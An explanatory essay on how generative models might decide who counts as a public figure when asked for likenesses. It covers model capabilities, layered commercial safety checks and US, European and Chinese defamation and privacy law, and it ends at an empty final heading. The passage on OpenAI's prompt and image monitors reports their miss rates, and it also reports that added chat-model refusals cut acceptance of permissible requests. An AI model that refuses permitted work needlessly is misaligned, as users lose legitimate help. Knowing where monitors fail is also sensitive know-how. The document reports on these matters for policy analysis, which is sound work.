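# How generative models should decide who is a public figure when asked for likenesses

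## How models reproduce real people, and why fame matters

Generative models produce pictures, video or speech on request, and many can depict real people. A user may want a politician in a cartoon, a grandmother in a repaired family photo, or a film actor in an advert. Developers allow some of these uses and forbid others. Their rules often depend on whether the person is a public figure, meaning someone the rule treats differently because of their office, fame or part in a public matter. The rule treats everyone else as a private person. The exact test varies between laws and between companies, but a model that receives a request still has to classify the person, sometimes from a name alone.

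### What a likeness is

A likeness is a face, body or voice by which others can recognise a real person. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, use the word only for visual depictions. The appeals court in *Midler v. Ford*, a US dispute over an imitated singing voice, had also taken "likeness" to mean a visual image. This definition is too narrow for models that clone speech, because people can recognise a familiar voice on the phone without seeing the speaker.

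Both definitions depend on recognition. Bariach and colleagues reviewed court cases dating back to 1858 and found no objective list of features that make a likeness. Judges and juries repeatedly asked whether viewers would identify the person. In one case, the cover of an album by the rapper Cardi B showed a model with his face out of view and another man's tattoo on his back. The court left it to the jury to decide whether people could identify the tattoo's owner. By the same reasoning, a simple cartoon can be a likeness if viewers recognize the person, and photorealism does not make a portrait a likeness if it resembles nobody.

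### Name, description or upload

A user can request a real person's likeness by naming the person, describing them without naming them, or uploading a photo, video or voice sample for the model to imitate (a reference upload).

An image model can draw only some people from their names, because it learns from pictures paired with captions. If thousands of captions attach one name to one face, the model links the two and can draw that face in a new setting. A name that rarely appears in the captions gives the model only hints about sex or ethnicity, so the model draws a plausible stranger.

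Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, tested this on 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from world-famous singers to people whose pages get very few views. Four downloadable models drew each person from the name alone, and face-recognition software measured how closely the results matched a real photograph. The more views a person's page had, the closer the match tended to be, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. The researchers also made up a similar name for each real one, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. For the least famous tenth of the real people, their statistical test distinguished the real names from the made-up ones about as well as chance.

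Correlations of that size leave a lot unexplained. Squared, they put fame's share of the variation in resemblance at roughly 13 to 28 per cent, though some of the remainder is noise in the face comparison itself. The models also differ among themselves. Given the name of the actress Casey Wilson, the two Stable Diffusion models produced something like her face and the two Flux models a generic woman's. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer commercial ones may well have learned more faces. Still, somebody who appears in a dozen captioned pictures is a long way from the 230 to 530 or so that older Stable Diffusion models needed, by the estimate of Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*

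A model's ability to draw someone from a name is too rough a sign of fame to define it. A request can also be harmful when the model lacks that ability. If a model invents a face for a little-known official and the user posts the picture under the official's real name, people who have never seen the official may believe the picture is real, even though it isn't a likeness.

Descriptions are harder to detect than names. "The country's prime minister" identifies one person as precisely as a name would, and "the actor who plays the detective in that series" does so for anyone who watches it. A filter that looks only for names misses both. The system has to work out whom the user means, which has become easier now that language models process prompts before the image generator does or share a network with it. Some systems can also search the web. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images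 2.0 describes a mode that uses live search. Search could in principle let a system depict almost anybody with a photo online from a name or description, but according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the documentation for its image models, two of the models currently cannot use pictures of real people found by web search.

An upload makes fame irrelevant to what the model can do. Bariach and colleagues call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person if it can produce that person from its training alone. With a reference photo it need not be, because the photo supplies the face. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, explain that the leading closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, take one or more reference images with an instruction and depict that person without any further training. Their tests covered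 about 300 people and ranged from travel snaps and studio portraits to sketches and film posters. The resemblance was imperfect. Faces drifted after repeated edits, in group scenes and where the person was small in the frame. (The researchers work at Phota Labs and were also testing the company's own remedy for this drift.)

Being obscure does not protect people from being reproduced when a user can supply photos of them. *AnyPhoto* (2026) tests its method for generating group pictures on rarely photographed people who did not appear in the training data, using one reference image for each person in the scene. Users can also retrain a downloadable model on a particular person, and the experiments in *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) did so with four photos each. Uploading photos is also becoming optional. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* reports that Google has connected its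 photo service to its image model, so that users who grant access to their collection can more easily generate pictures of people close to them.

The danger to a private person comes mostly from uploads. A famous person is exposed to every route, including the easiest, which is typing a name. A developer that guards only against famous names protects the people its model can already draw, but leaves everyone else unprotected.

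### Where a system can step in

Large commercial services put several checks around the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one such arrangement. A language model first compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it before image generation begins. In a chat product, the chat model may refuse the request. If the request passes, a separate model called a safety monitor checks the prompt and any uploaded images together against the policy. Checking them together matters for likenesses because a beach photo and the prompt "remove the jacket" are each harmless alone but may be harmful together. The monitor also checks the generated image, and the user sees it only if it passes.

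These stages have different evidence about who the person is. The chat model has the user's words and the earlier conversation. For an upload, the monitor may have a face but no name, so a rule that depends on fame requires it either to recognise the face or to decide without knowing who the person is. The check on the finished image can catch a recognisable person who isn't named in the prompt.

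OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 helps show why one check is not enough. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and 685 of the resulting pictures broke its policy. OpenAI reports that its check on images caught 87.3 per cent of them and its check on prompts caught 77.2 per cent. Together, the checks caught 96.1 per cent and missed 27 pictures. These figures cover everything the policy forbids, including violence and sexual content, so they don't give a separate error rate for likenesses.

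Extra checks can also block permissible requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports the effect of adding refusals by the chat model to the other safeguards when image generation launched in GPT-4o. On prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the system, the score for avoiding forbidden output rose from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent, while the score for not refusing permissible requests fell from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent. On prompts that resembled everyday use, the latter score fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. A satirist's request probably looks more like the testers' prompts than like a request for a birthday card, so the larger drop may be the better guide to how satirists fare.

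None of this binds someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer, because they decide which checks to keep.

### Two opposite reasons to ask about fame

A developer could apply one rule to everybody. Those that ask about fame have reasons that pull in opposite directions.

Freedom of expression is one reason to allow freer depiction of public figures. People criticise and mock those who hold power, news organisations report on them, and teachers and historians explain what they did, and much of this work involves showing them. If a cartoonist needed the prime minister's consent for every drawing, the prime minister could veto political cartoons. A private person's neighbours have no comparable need to see that person in invented scenes.

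The other reason is that false depictions of famous people are more useful to those who want to deceive or profit. Bariach and colleagues give several examples. Realistic pictures of Donald Trump under arrest circulated around the time of his indictment, a fake meeting between Pope Francis and "satanic priests" fed conspiracy theories, and celebrities' faces appeared in fraudulent promotions for dubious products. Advertisers have tried something similar without AI. In 2019, the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model who, she alleged, looked strikingly like her. A convincing fake also forces a politician to spend time denying something that never happened, and the denial spreads the story.

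Reference uploads make the deception problem worse because a user can place the same person in a series of invented scenes. Viewers tend to trust pictures that agree with one another, but *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that agreement between images made from the same references is weak evidence that anything took place.

Often both reasons apply to a single picture. A picture of a politician in handcuffs may deceive people who don't know it is a joke. Bariach and colleagues observe that a misleading image of a politician may do no harm while only its creator has it, but may do great harm once it spreads. This makes the decision difficult for a model, which has to choose whether to produce the image before anyone can share it.

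OpenAI has acted on both reasons at different times. In its DALL·E series, it used technical measures meant to block images of any public figure, so fame made the rule stricter, though users could still generate an imaginary senator. With GPT-4o in March 2025, the company dropped the general block for adults and let public figures opt out instead. It said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political speech, among other uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

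The change made the rule for public figures looser than DALL·E's, but they still had no less protection than private people, because OpenAI applied the same safeguards that it used for edits of uploaded photos of people in general. A rule based entirely on the argument from expression would go further, and permit a mocking scene of a minister while refusing the same scene with the minister's neighbour. Being a public figure can therefore be a reason for refusal or for permission, depending on the policy, so a model that has learned only who is famous lacks the information to decide whether to refuse.

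### Four people and three requests

Four invented people will serve as test cases. The first is the prime minister of a mid-sized country. The second is the mayor of a small town, whom most residents would recognise but almost nobody would thirty miles away. The third is a film star whose films fill cinemas in one region of the world but have almost no audience elsewhere. The fourth is a woman whom a passer-by filmed losing her temper with a parking attendant. Millions watched the clip, but she has never sought attention.

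A user makes the same three requests about each of them:

- a cartoon of the person asleep at a desk while the paperwork piles up;
- a photorealistic scene of the person boarding a private jet, which never happened;
- a recorded apology, thirty seconds long, in a clone of the person's voice, which the person never made.

The case for free expression is strongest for the cartoon, because hardly anyone would take it for a record of events. The jet scene could pass for a news photograph, which would be unremarkable for the film star but close to an accusation for the mayor of a small town. The apology attributes words to someone who never said them, and a listener has fewer clues than a viewer that something is fake.

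The four also differ in how a user would identify them. A name, a description or an uploaded photo should each work for the prime minister, and recorded speeches are easy to find for a voice sample. The mayor's name would probably produce the face of a stranger or of a better-known person with the same name, but a user could upload the portrait from the town's website, and the council may post recordings of its meetings. Whether the film star's name works depends on how many captioned pictures from that region were in the training data, which has little to do with the star's popularity there. Most people who would recognise the woman in the clip do not know her name, so they would describe her or upload a frame of the video, and the voice sample would have to come from the same few seconds of shouting.

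## Defamation law: who has entered public debate

US defamation law gives the most detailed legal answer to the question of who counts as a public figure. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. To win damages for it in the US, a public figure has to prove far more than a private person does. Judges created the category to protect argument about public affairs, so it depends more on a person's role in public life than on how many people would recognize them.

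### From officials to public figures

In 1960 the New York Times printed an advertisement supporting civil rights demonstrations by black students in Alabama. Some details were wrong, and a police commissioner sued. Under Alabama law the newspaper could avoid liability only by proving the advertisement true, however careful it had been. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that this rule would deter people from criticising officials. Since then, public officials have been able to win damages for a falsehood about their official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

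The name "actual malice" is misleading because the standard doesn't require spite. Recklessness here means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, so a journalist who merely fails to check isn't reckless. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz sued CNN over its coverage of his remarks at Donald Trump's 2020 impeachment trial. He lost because, as the ABA Journal reports, the appeals court found that the evidence suggested the reporters sincerely believed their accusations, even if they were mistaken.

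In 1967 the Court extended the rule to "public figures" in *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* and a companion case. A magazine had accused Wally Butts, of the University of Georgia, of fixing a football game. The Associated Press had misreported what Edwin Walker, a former general, did during a campus riot. Neither man held public office. According to the legal scholar Mark Strasser, the Court found that Butts was a public figure by position alone, while Walker had thrust himself into an important controversy.

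In *Rosenbloom v. Metromedia* (1971), some of the justices proposed requiring proof of actual malice in defamation suits over any story on a matter of public interest, whether or not its subject was a public figure. No majority adopted that reasoning, and the Court rejected it in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974).

After a policeman killed a youth, the family hired Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, to sue the policeman. A magazine that promoted the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, then accused Gertz of helping to frame the policeman. It called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. The managing editor had made no effort to check these claims but didn't know they were false, so Gertz would lose his libel suit if he was a public figure.

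The Court decided that he was a private person. He had been an officer of civic and professional groups and had published books and articles on law, so he was known in some circles, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. His part in the affair was also small. He attended the inquest for his clients, but took no part in the prosecution and never discussed the case with the press. For private people like him, states may set a lower standard than actual malice, as long as they require some fault, such as carelessness.

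Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, described three ways of being a public figure:

- An all-purpose public figure has such wide fame or influence that the actual malice rule applies in every context.
- A limited-purpose public figure has joined a particular public controversy, or events have drawn them into it, and they are public only for the issues it raises.
- An involuntary public figure reaches that position without any deliberate act. Powell thought genuine examples "must be exceedingly rare".

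### The Waldbaum test

Powell's descriptions left lower courts with a lot to work out, and Judge Tamm turned them into a procedure in *Eric Waldbaum v. Fairchild Publications, Inc* (1980). Waldbaum had run Greenbelt, the second-largest consumer cooperative in the country. He fought for unit pricing and readable dates on food, and invited the press to meetings he held. When the board dismissed him, a trade newspaper ran a five-sentence article on page 35, which said that Greenbelt had been losing money and retrenching. Waldbaum sued, saying this was false, but admitted that he couldn't prove actual malice.

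Under Tamm's procedure, a court first checks whether the plaintiff is an all-purpose public figure. He reserved this status for celebrities whose names are household words and whose doings the public follows. Evidence can include surveys of name recognition, earlier press coverage and signs that other people change their behaviour in response to the plaintiff. In Tamm's view, a large percentage of well-informed citizens must know the name, though not necessarily a majority of the public. Both sides agreed that Waldbaum did not meet this standard.

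The court then takes three steps to decide whether the person is a limited-purpose public figure:

1. It identifies the public controversy. People must already have been arguing about a specific question whose outcome would affect others besides those directly involved. News coverage alone does not make a controversy.
2. It examines the person's role. They must have been trying to influence the outcome, or have held a position from which a reasonable observer would expect them to. A minor part isn't enough.
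3. It checks whether the statement is relevant to that role. The actual malice rule does not cover falsehoods on unrelated matters.

Waldbaum lost because he met all three conditions. Retailers and consumers were debating the policies he promoted, he was a leading advocate of them, and his company's finances were evidence of whether the policies worked. If the newspaper had instead invented a story about his marriage, he would have counted as a private person for that story under the same test.

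One consequence, which Tamm admitted looks odd, is that a near-celebrity who has taken no part in any controversy remains a private figure, while an obscure campaigner can be a public figure on one issue. He explained that the press may assume a true celebrity has influence over many matters, but a court needs evidence that a less famous person has influence over a particular one.

Tamm also required courts to judge status by how a reasonable person would have seen it, regardless of what the reporter knew or believed. A senator's status is therefore the same even if the journalist has never heard of them, and this should also hold when a model fails to recognise them.

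### Attention without a public role

In three decisions, the US Supreme Court held that public attention alone does not make someone a public figure. *Time v. Firestone* (1976) concerned a magazine's report on the divorce of a tyre heir and his socially prominent wife. Florida's highest court had called the divorce a "cause celebre", and Time argued that it must therefore be a public controversy. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a controversy does not become a public controversy just because it interests the public. Mary Alice Firestone had held press conferences during the proceedings, but she had not been trying to settle any question that mattered to other people.

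In 1958 Ilya Wolston failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet espionage, and he pleaded guilty to contempt of court. Newspapers covered the matter for about a month. According to counsel at the US Supreme Court, the trial judge had found that Wolston lived a thoroughly private life before this and mostly managed to return to one. A book published in 1974 listed him as a Soviet agent. The trial judge thought Wolston had made himself a public figure by ignoring the summons, but the US Supreme Court disagreed in *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979). The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether he would have lost that status over the intervening years.

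In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, decided on the same day as *Wolston*, the attention came from the alleged defamation. Senator William Proxmire had given a mocking award for wasteful spending to the agencies that funded Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression in monkeys. Hutchinson sued and appeared in the news, and Proxmire's side cited his access to the media as a sign that he was a public figure. The Court held that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the person they attacked famous. It also held that general public concern about government spending was not a specific controversy that Hutchinson had joined.

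Following *Hutchinson*, Tamm considered only evidence of public-figure status that predated the disputed publication. Without that limit, a newspaper could libel an unknown person and then cite the resulting uproar as proof that the person was a public figure.

### Access and voluntary exposure

Powell offered two reasons for protecting public figures less. Public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a falsehood, and they have voluntarily exposed themselves to scrutiny. He considered the second reason more important. He admitted that neither generalisation holds in every case, but thought courts needed broad rules because deciding each case from scratch would be unpredictable.

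The argument from access still holds even though nearly everyone can now publish a reply on social media. If an account on a social network were enough, hardly anyone would still be private. Powell was writing about *effective* communication, and a correction that reaches two hundred followers does little about a clip that reached millions, most of whom will never look for the correction. He conceded that even for the famous "the truth rarely catches up with a lie". The woman in the viral clip might get a television interview, but she would get it because of the clip. In *Hutchinson* the Court looked for regular and continuing access to the media, and a chance to respond to the attack did not qualify.

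Access can vary widely among people with some public profile, as college sport shows. McCann and Chavez-Salinas (2026), in *The Gist of It*, argue that a broad idea of the public figure leaves fairly obscure college athletes with less protection despite their limited access. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, over a New York Times story about a fatal shooting, according to CBS News' *New York Times defamed ex-college basketball player Kai Spears* (2026). Kennedy (2026), in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, explains that Spears was treated as a private figure, so he only had to show negligence, and notes that Spears' status may come up again on appeal.

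The voluntary exposure rationale has held up better, at least for people who post to win an argument. They chose to enter the debate, but most of them are probably still private because *Waldbaum* requires more than a trivial or tangential part in it. The woman in the viral clip did not choose to enter it. Publishing an apology or talking to a reporter afterward shouldn't by itself make her public, because Tamm accepted that people may respond to coverage of themselves without trying to shape a controversy.

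People who choose a conspicuous job are a harder case. In *Lohrenz v. Donnelly* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court on which Tamm had sat, applied his test to one of the US Navy's first two women combat pilots. People were already arguing about women in combat, and the court held that a central role in the argument "came with the territory" when she chose combat jets. That is rather thin consent, because she volunteered to fly, and other people's objections to her flying did much to make her a public figure. The same court had gone further in 1985, when it classed an air traffic controller as an involuntary public figure because he had been on duty when an airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain.

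Voluntary exposure is a better reason than access to the media to permit likenesses of powerful people, provided the depiction concerns the role they took on. Access helps less against a realistic video than against a written rumour, because a politician who calls a press conference to deny the video must ask viewers to disbelieve what they think they saw.

### Challenges to Sullivan

Two Supreme Court justices would reconsider the actual malice standard for public figures. In March 2025, the Court declined to hear casino developer Steve Wynn's challenge to *Sullivan*. In June 2026, it declined to hear Dershowitz's appeal, which asked it to abandon the standard at least for public figures who are private citizens. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented from that refusal in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026). Thomas argued that the standard has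 no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims to damages. Quinn reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* that no other justice has shown interest in revisiting the standard.

Trump's case against CNN is also before the US Supreme Court. He filed his petition in August 2026, and the docket for *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026) shows that the Court asked CNN for a response on 30 September. The ABA Journal reports that an earlier filing previewed the narrower question of when a jury, rather than a judge, should decide whether the public would take a statement as opinion or fact. *Sullivan* remains the law. If the Court abandoned it, US defamation law would have much less use for the public-figure category, but cartoonists' reasons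 for drawing a president would not change.

### Countries without the category

English defamation law has no separate class of public figures. Under the Defamation Act 2013, everyone who sues must show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The publisher has a defence if they can show that the statement was substantially true or honest opinion, or that it was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. A claimant's public office still matters as evidence, since a minister's spending is more obviously a public matter than a neighbour's, but it doesn't change what the claimant has to prove.

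Canada's Supreme Court rejected the actual malice rule in 1995. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), it created a defence for publishers who report on a matter of public interest and try diligently to verify what they publish. The court warned that curiosity about well-known people's private lives does not by itself make a subject a matter of public interest. Australia's High Court also declined to follow *Sullivan*, and in 1997 it instead protected reasonable publication on government and political matters.

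These systems resemble the idea that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Gertz*, except that they require more care from the publisher. Powell objected partly because he thought judges should not have to decide which topics deserve public discussion. But judges do something very similar in the first step of the *Waldbaum* test, when they decide whether a dispute counts as a public controversy. A developer that abandoned the public-figure category would therefore still need its model to judge whether the subject of a request was of public concern.

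### From statements to likenesses

In the US cases, status depends on the topic, so the same man can be a public figure in one picture and a private figure in another. A picture of Waldbaum beside empty supermarket shelves would comment on his policies, but a picture of him shouting at his children would not. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that in an Alabama case, the court treated a football coach as a limited-purpose public figure for a statement by the body that governs college sport, but as a private figure for statements by another man. A classifier that labels people "public" or "private" therefore needs the topic of the picture as well as the person's name.

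The rule from *Hutchinson* applies here too. Suppose someone makes a fake video of a private person, and it spreads so widely that newspapers report on it. A system that measured fame by counting search results might then permit more fakes of that person. To prevent this, it would need to check when the coverage began and what prompted it.

The actual malice standard fits photorealistic generated images poorly. It protects people who get facts wrong in good faith, but a user who orders a realistic scene that never happened usually knows that it never happened. If the user passes the image off as real and it damages the subject's reputation, even a public figure may well be able to prove actual malice. A cartoon is safer because nobody takes it as a factual claim. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), when it protected a crude parody of a famous preacher. Developers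 therefore cannot use the public-figure doctrine to justify deceptive pictures of politicians.

The prime minister, who holds high office and is a household name, is the easiest of the four test people to classify. The cartoon of the prime minister asleep at the desk is criticism of official conduct, the kind of speech the Court set out to protect in *Sullivan*. The private jet and the recorded apology may also concern official conduct, but they are deliberate falsehoods if the user presents them as genuine.

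The mayor of the small town gets nearly the same treatment, despite being unknown thirty miles away. An official does not need to be famous under *Sullivan*. The Court later explained that the rule covers at least those government employees who have, or appear to have, substantial responsibility for public affairs. It applies to statements about anything that bears on their fitness for office. A cartoon of the mayor accepting a jet trip from a building contractor would qualify, but an invented scene from a family birthday party probably would not. A system that relied on fame alone would misclassify the mayor on the subjects residents most need to discuss.

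A film star could be an all-purpose public figure at home and a private person abroad. Tamm thought that public-figure status depended on how well known someone was where the statement appeared, and that nationwide fame was unnecessary. If a publication had a wider audience, he suggested, a court might treat the person as public for the readers who know them and private for the rest. A court can adjust damages to reflect that split, but a model must either make the picture or refuse.

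The woman in the viral clip is a private figure for all three requests. Millions of people watched her, but as in *Firestone*, their interest didn't turn a personal quarrel into a public controversy. Even if the clip started a debate about parking enforcement, she would become a public figure only by playing a significant role in it, though the air traffic controller's case suggests that some courts might find that she did. Because she is private, she could win a defamation suit by proving carelessness if someone published the fake apology as real and it damaged her reputation. Her private status wouldn't help her against a cartoon or an invented scene that made no damaging factual claim.

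## Privacy law: who has a role in public life

In European privacy cases, judges usually consider a genuine photograph or an accurate report, and ask whether showing the person in that way contributes to public debate. The person's role in public life affects the answer but doesn't settle it, so a court can call someone a public figure and still forbid the picture. In American libel cases, by contrast, judges classify the plaintiff to determine what that person must prove about a falsehood.

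The question of who has a role in public life comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states. Article 8 protects private life, including a person's picture, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights gives the two equal weight, so judges must balance them case by case.

### A broad definition

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, debated privacy after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Its Resolution 1165, *Right to privacy* (1998), defines public figures as people who hold public office or use public resources and, more broadly, anyone with "a role in public life". That role can be in any field, including sport, business and the arts as well as politics.

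Read literally, the Assembly's definition of a public figure covers the treasurer of a village sports club. The Assembly could define the term so broadly because being a public figure has few consequences under its approach. It accepted that citizens may have a legitimate interest in some facts about public figures' private lives, particularly those of politicians, but it criticised media that claim their readers are entitled to know everything. A developer that used the same definition in a rule permitting likenesses of public figures would permit far more than the Assembly had in mind.

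### Germany's consent rule

Germany's art-copyright act (KUG) has regulated portraits since 1907. It followed a scandal over photographs of Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor, on his deathbed. Section 22 forbids distributing or publicly displaying a person's picture without their consent. Section 23(1) makes exceptions, above all for pictures "from the domain of contemporary history", but also for pictures of assemblies and processions, and for landscapes in which people appear only incidentally. Under section 23(2), an exception does not apply if publication would harm a legitimate interest of the person shown.

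The main exception is for a type of picture, but German lawyers used it to classify people. An "absolute" person of contemporary history attracted public attention generally, because of their status and importance. A "relative" person attracted it only through a particular event, such as a notorious trial, and publishers could show them without consent only in connection with that event. A relative person resembled a limited-purpose public figure in US law, but didn't need to have tried to influence anything.

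Neither term appears in the statute. The division gave editors a simple rule but left an absolute person with very little privacy outside the home.

### Caroline von Hannover's holidays

Princess Caroline of Monaco, later Caroline von Hannover, spent years trying to stop German magazines from publishing photographs of her daily life, including shopping, cycling, skiing and, in one blurred series, tripping over at a beach club. A Hamburg court decided that she was an "absolute person of contemporary history" and that such a person had no right to privacy outside the home.

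Higher courts gave her slightly more protection. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice extended it to secluded places where she clearly wanted to be alone, such as the far end of a restaurant courtyard. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court also objected to three photographs of her with her children. It allowed the others, reasoning that entertainment also helps people form opinions, because celebrities embody ways of life that others adopt or reject.

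In *Case of Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Germany had failed to protect von Hannover's private life. She represented her family at charitable and cultural events but held no state office in Monaco, and the pictures showed only her private activities. The judges thought that the "absolute" label might suit politicians exercising official functions, but that it could not justify exposing someone who interested the public only because of her family. Judge Cabral Barreto (2004) agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. His *Concurring Opinion* quotes the majority's test, under which the "decisive factor" was what the photos and articles contributed to a debate of general interest.

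German judges then abandoned the absolute category and required a reason for publishing each photograph. Caroline and her husband, Prince Ernst August, challenged pictures from their skiing holidays under the new approach. Two of the pictures showed them walking in St. Moritz. The German courts allowed the one published beside an article about the illness of her father, the reigning prince, and how his children were looking after him, but barred the one beside an article about royals enjoying the snow. They also barred a picture of the couple on a chair lift.

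The couple lost their complaint in Strasbourg about the picture that the German courts had allowed. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (no. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a ruler's illness was a matter of general interest and that the photograph supported the report. It also declared that the couple were public figures, whether or not Caroline had official duties. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 judgment, which had called her a "private" individual, but the label mattered little in either case. The difference came from the accompanying articles, since the two walks looked much alike and she was equally famous in both.

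The 2012 judgment listed five criteria for the balance:

- whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about;
- how the person has behaved towards the media before;
- the content, form and consequences of the publication, including how widely it circulates;
- the circumstances in which the photograph was taken, including whether the person consented.

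The court has recognised a general interest in cases about sport and performing artists, as well as politics and crime. It found none in a president's rumoured marital difficulties or a famous singer's money troubles. Past cooperation with journalists weakens a person's claim to privacy but doesn't remove all protection.

Cases like the St. Moritz pictures are hard for an image generator to judge because it has no way to check what article the user will put beside the picture. A court can examine the finished page, but a model has only the request and perhaps some conversation. Any purpose the user states may also be a pretext. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised this risk with magazines, and held that an article written merely as an excuse to print a celebrity's photograph contributes nothing to public opinion.

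### An actor at the beer festival

On the same day in 2012, the Strasbourg court decided a case about a German television actor, whom the judgment calls X. He was well known for playing a police superintendent in a popular series, according to *Axel Springer AG v Germany*, a case summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. Police arrested him for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival in 2004. The publisher Axel Springer reported the arrest and later the conviction, and German courts ruled against both articles.

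The Strasbourg judges found, by twelve votes to five, that Germany had violated the publisher's freedom of expression. They used most of the criteria from Caroline's case, but also considered how the publisher had obtained its information, whether it was true, and how severe the penalty was. A prosecutor had confirmed the facts, and X had given interviews about his private life, which reduced the privacy he could expect.

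The German courts had disagreed about how well known X was. One thought that he was not at the centre of public attention, while another found him well known and very popular. The Strasbourg court said that national courts should be the main judges of how well known someone is, especially when the person is known mainly in one country. This is sensible, since a judge from elsewhere may never have heard of a German detective series. The Strasbourg court still examined the evidence itself. Broadcasters had shown 103 episodes, 54 of them with X in the leading role, and he had fan clubs. The court concluded that he was a public figure, and that playing a policeman increased the public's interest in his arrest.

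The judgment upheld Axel Springer's right to report what X had done, but it is a weaker precedent for likenesses because it did not decide whether the publisher could also publish pictures of him. A German court had separately barred the photographs that accompanied the articles, and Axel Springer had not challenged that order.

The European Court of Human Rights allows each country some latitude and requires strong reasons to overrule a national court that has applied the criteria properly. Courts in two countries could therefore treat the same picture differently without either violating the Convention.

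### The surgeon nobody has heard of

Search engines have had to make many similar judgements. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. It made an exception where the public has a stronger interest in finding the information, for example because of the person's role in public life. EU data protection authorities then published criteria for handling disputes.

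The authorities admitted that nobody could define a role in public life with certainty, but said that politicians, senior public officials, business people and members of the regulated professions usually have one. They treated this as a wider group than "public figures", whom they associated with media exposure. Their rule of thumb was to ask whether access to the information would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct.

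This test includes some people who are not famous. A surgeon unknown outside her hospital has a role in public life when the subject is botched operations, but not when it is her divorce. Under the criteria, search results should not normally reveal details of even famous people's health or families.

In *Politicians as a Species of "Public Figure" and the Right to Privacy*, Doherty finds that in the Convention cases, being a public figure has only a limited effect on the privacy someone can expect. The effect is broader for politicians, and he argues that the reasons for this also apply to others who wield power.

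The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, still accepts the 2014 criteria. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) explain that current law puts the burden on the search engine. If someone objects because of their particular situation, the company must remove the link unless it can show compelling grounds to keep it. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a short guide for search companies, includes two useful examples. A company may refuse a high-ranking official who wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their office. It should normally agree when an adult objects to an embarrassing forum post they wrote at 14. (Old information is generally easier to remove, though a public role can outlast the news about it.)

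A developer could use this test to identify whose conduct the public has reason to discuss. It would be harder to use it to justify generating a person's likeness. The test permits links to stay up because people may need the information behind them, and a generated picture of the official taking a bribe contains no such information.

### England and China

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set a narrower rule in *Campbell v. MGN*, seven weeks before the first von Hannover judgment. The Daily Mirror had reported that the fashion model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous and printed photographs of her outside a meeting. Because she had publicly denied taking drugs, she accepted that the paper could correct the record by reporting that she was addicted and in treatment. She objected to the details of the treatment and to the photographs, and won by three votes to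 two.

In Campbell v MGN, the judges first asked whether Naomi Campbell had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and only then balanced it against free expression. Lady Hale, in the majority, thought Campbell could not have complained about a picture of her going out to buy milk. Her case depended on what the published pictures revealed about her health. Caroline von Hannover, by contrast, won at the European Court of Human Rights over photographs of her shopping. English appeal judges have since held that a claim over private information can succeed even if the information is false, which might help the victim of a fabricated hospital photograph.

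Like the KUG, China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, starts from consent, but it goes further. Article 1018 covers any outward image that lets others identify a person. Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish such an image without consent unless the law provides otherwise, and it expressly covers forgery by information technology. Article 1023 extends the portrait rules to voices where they can be applied.

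The exceptions in Article 1020 depend on the use. They include teaching, unavoidable use in news reporting, and other acts that protect the public interest. None covers public figures as such, although Article 998 lets courts consider the victim's occupation when deciding liability. For developers, the most important difference from German law may be that the Chinese rule includes the word "make", so generating a portrait may be enough to breach it. Section 22 of the KUG concerns distribution and display, so a user who generates a portrait and keeps it private doesn't breach that section.

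### Can an invented scene serve public debate?

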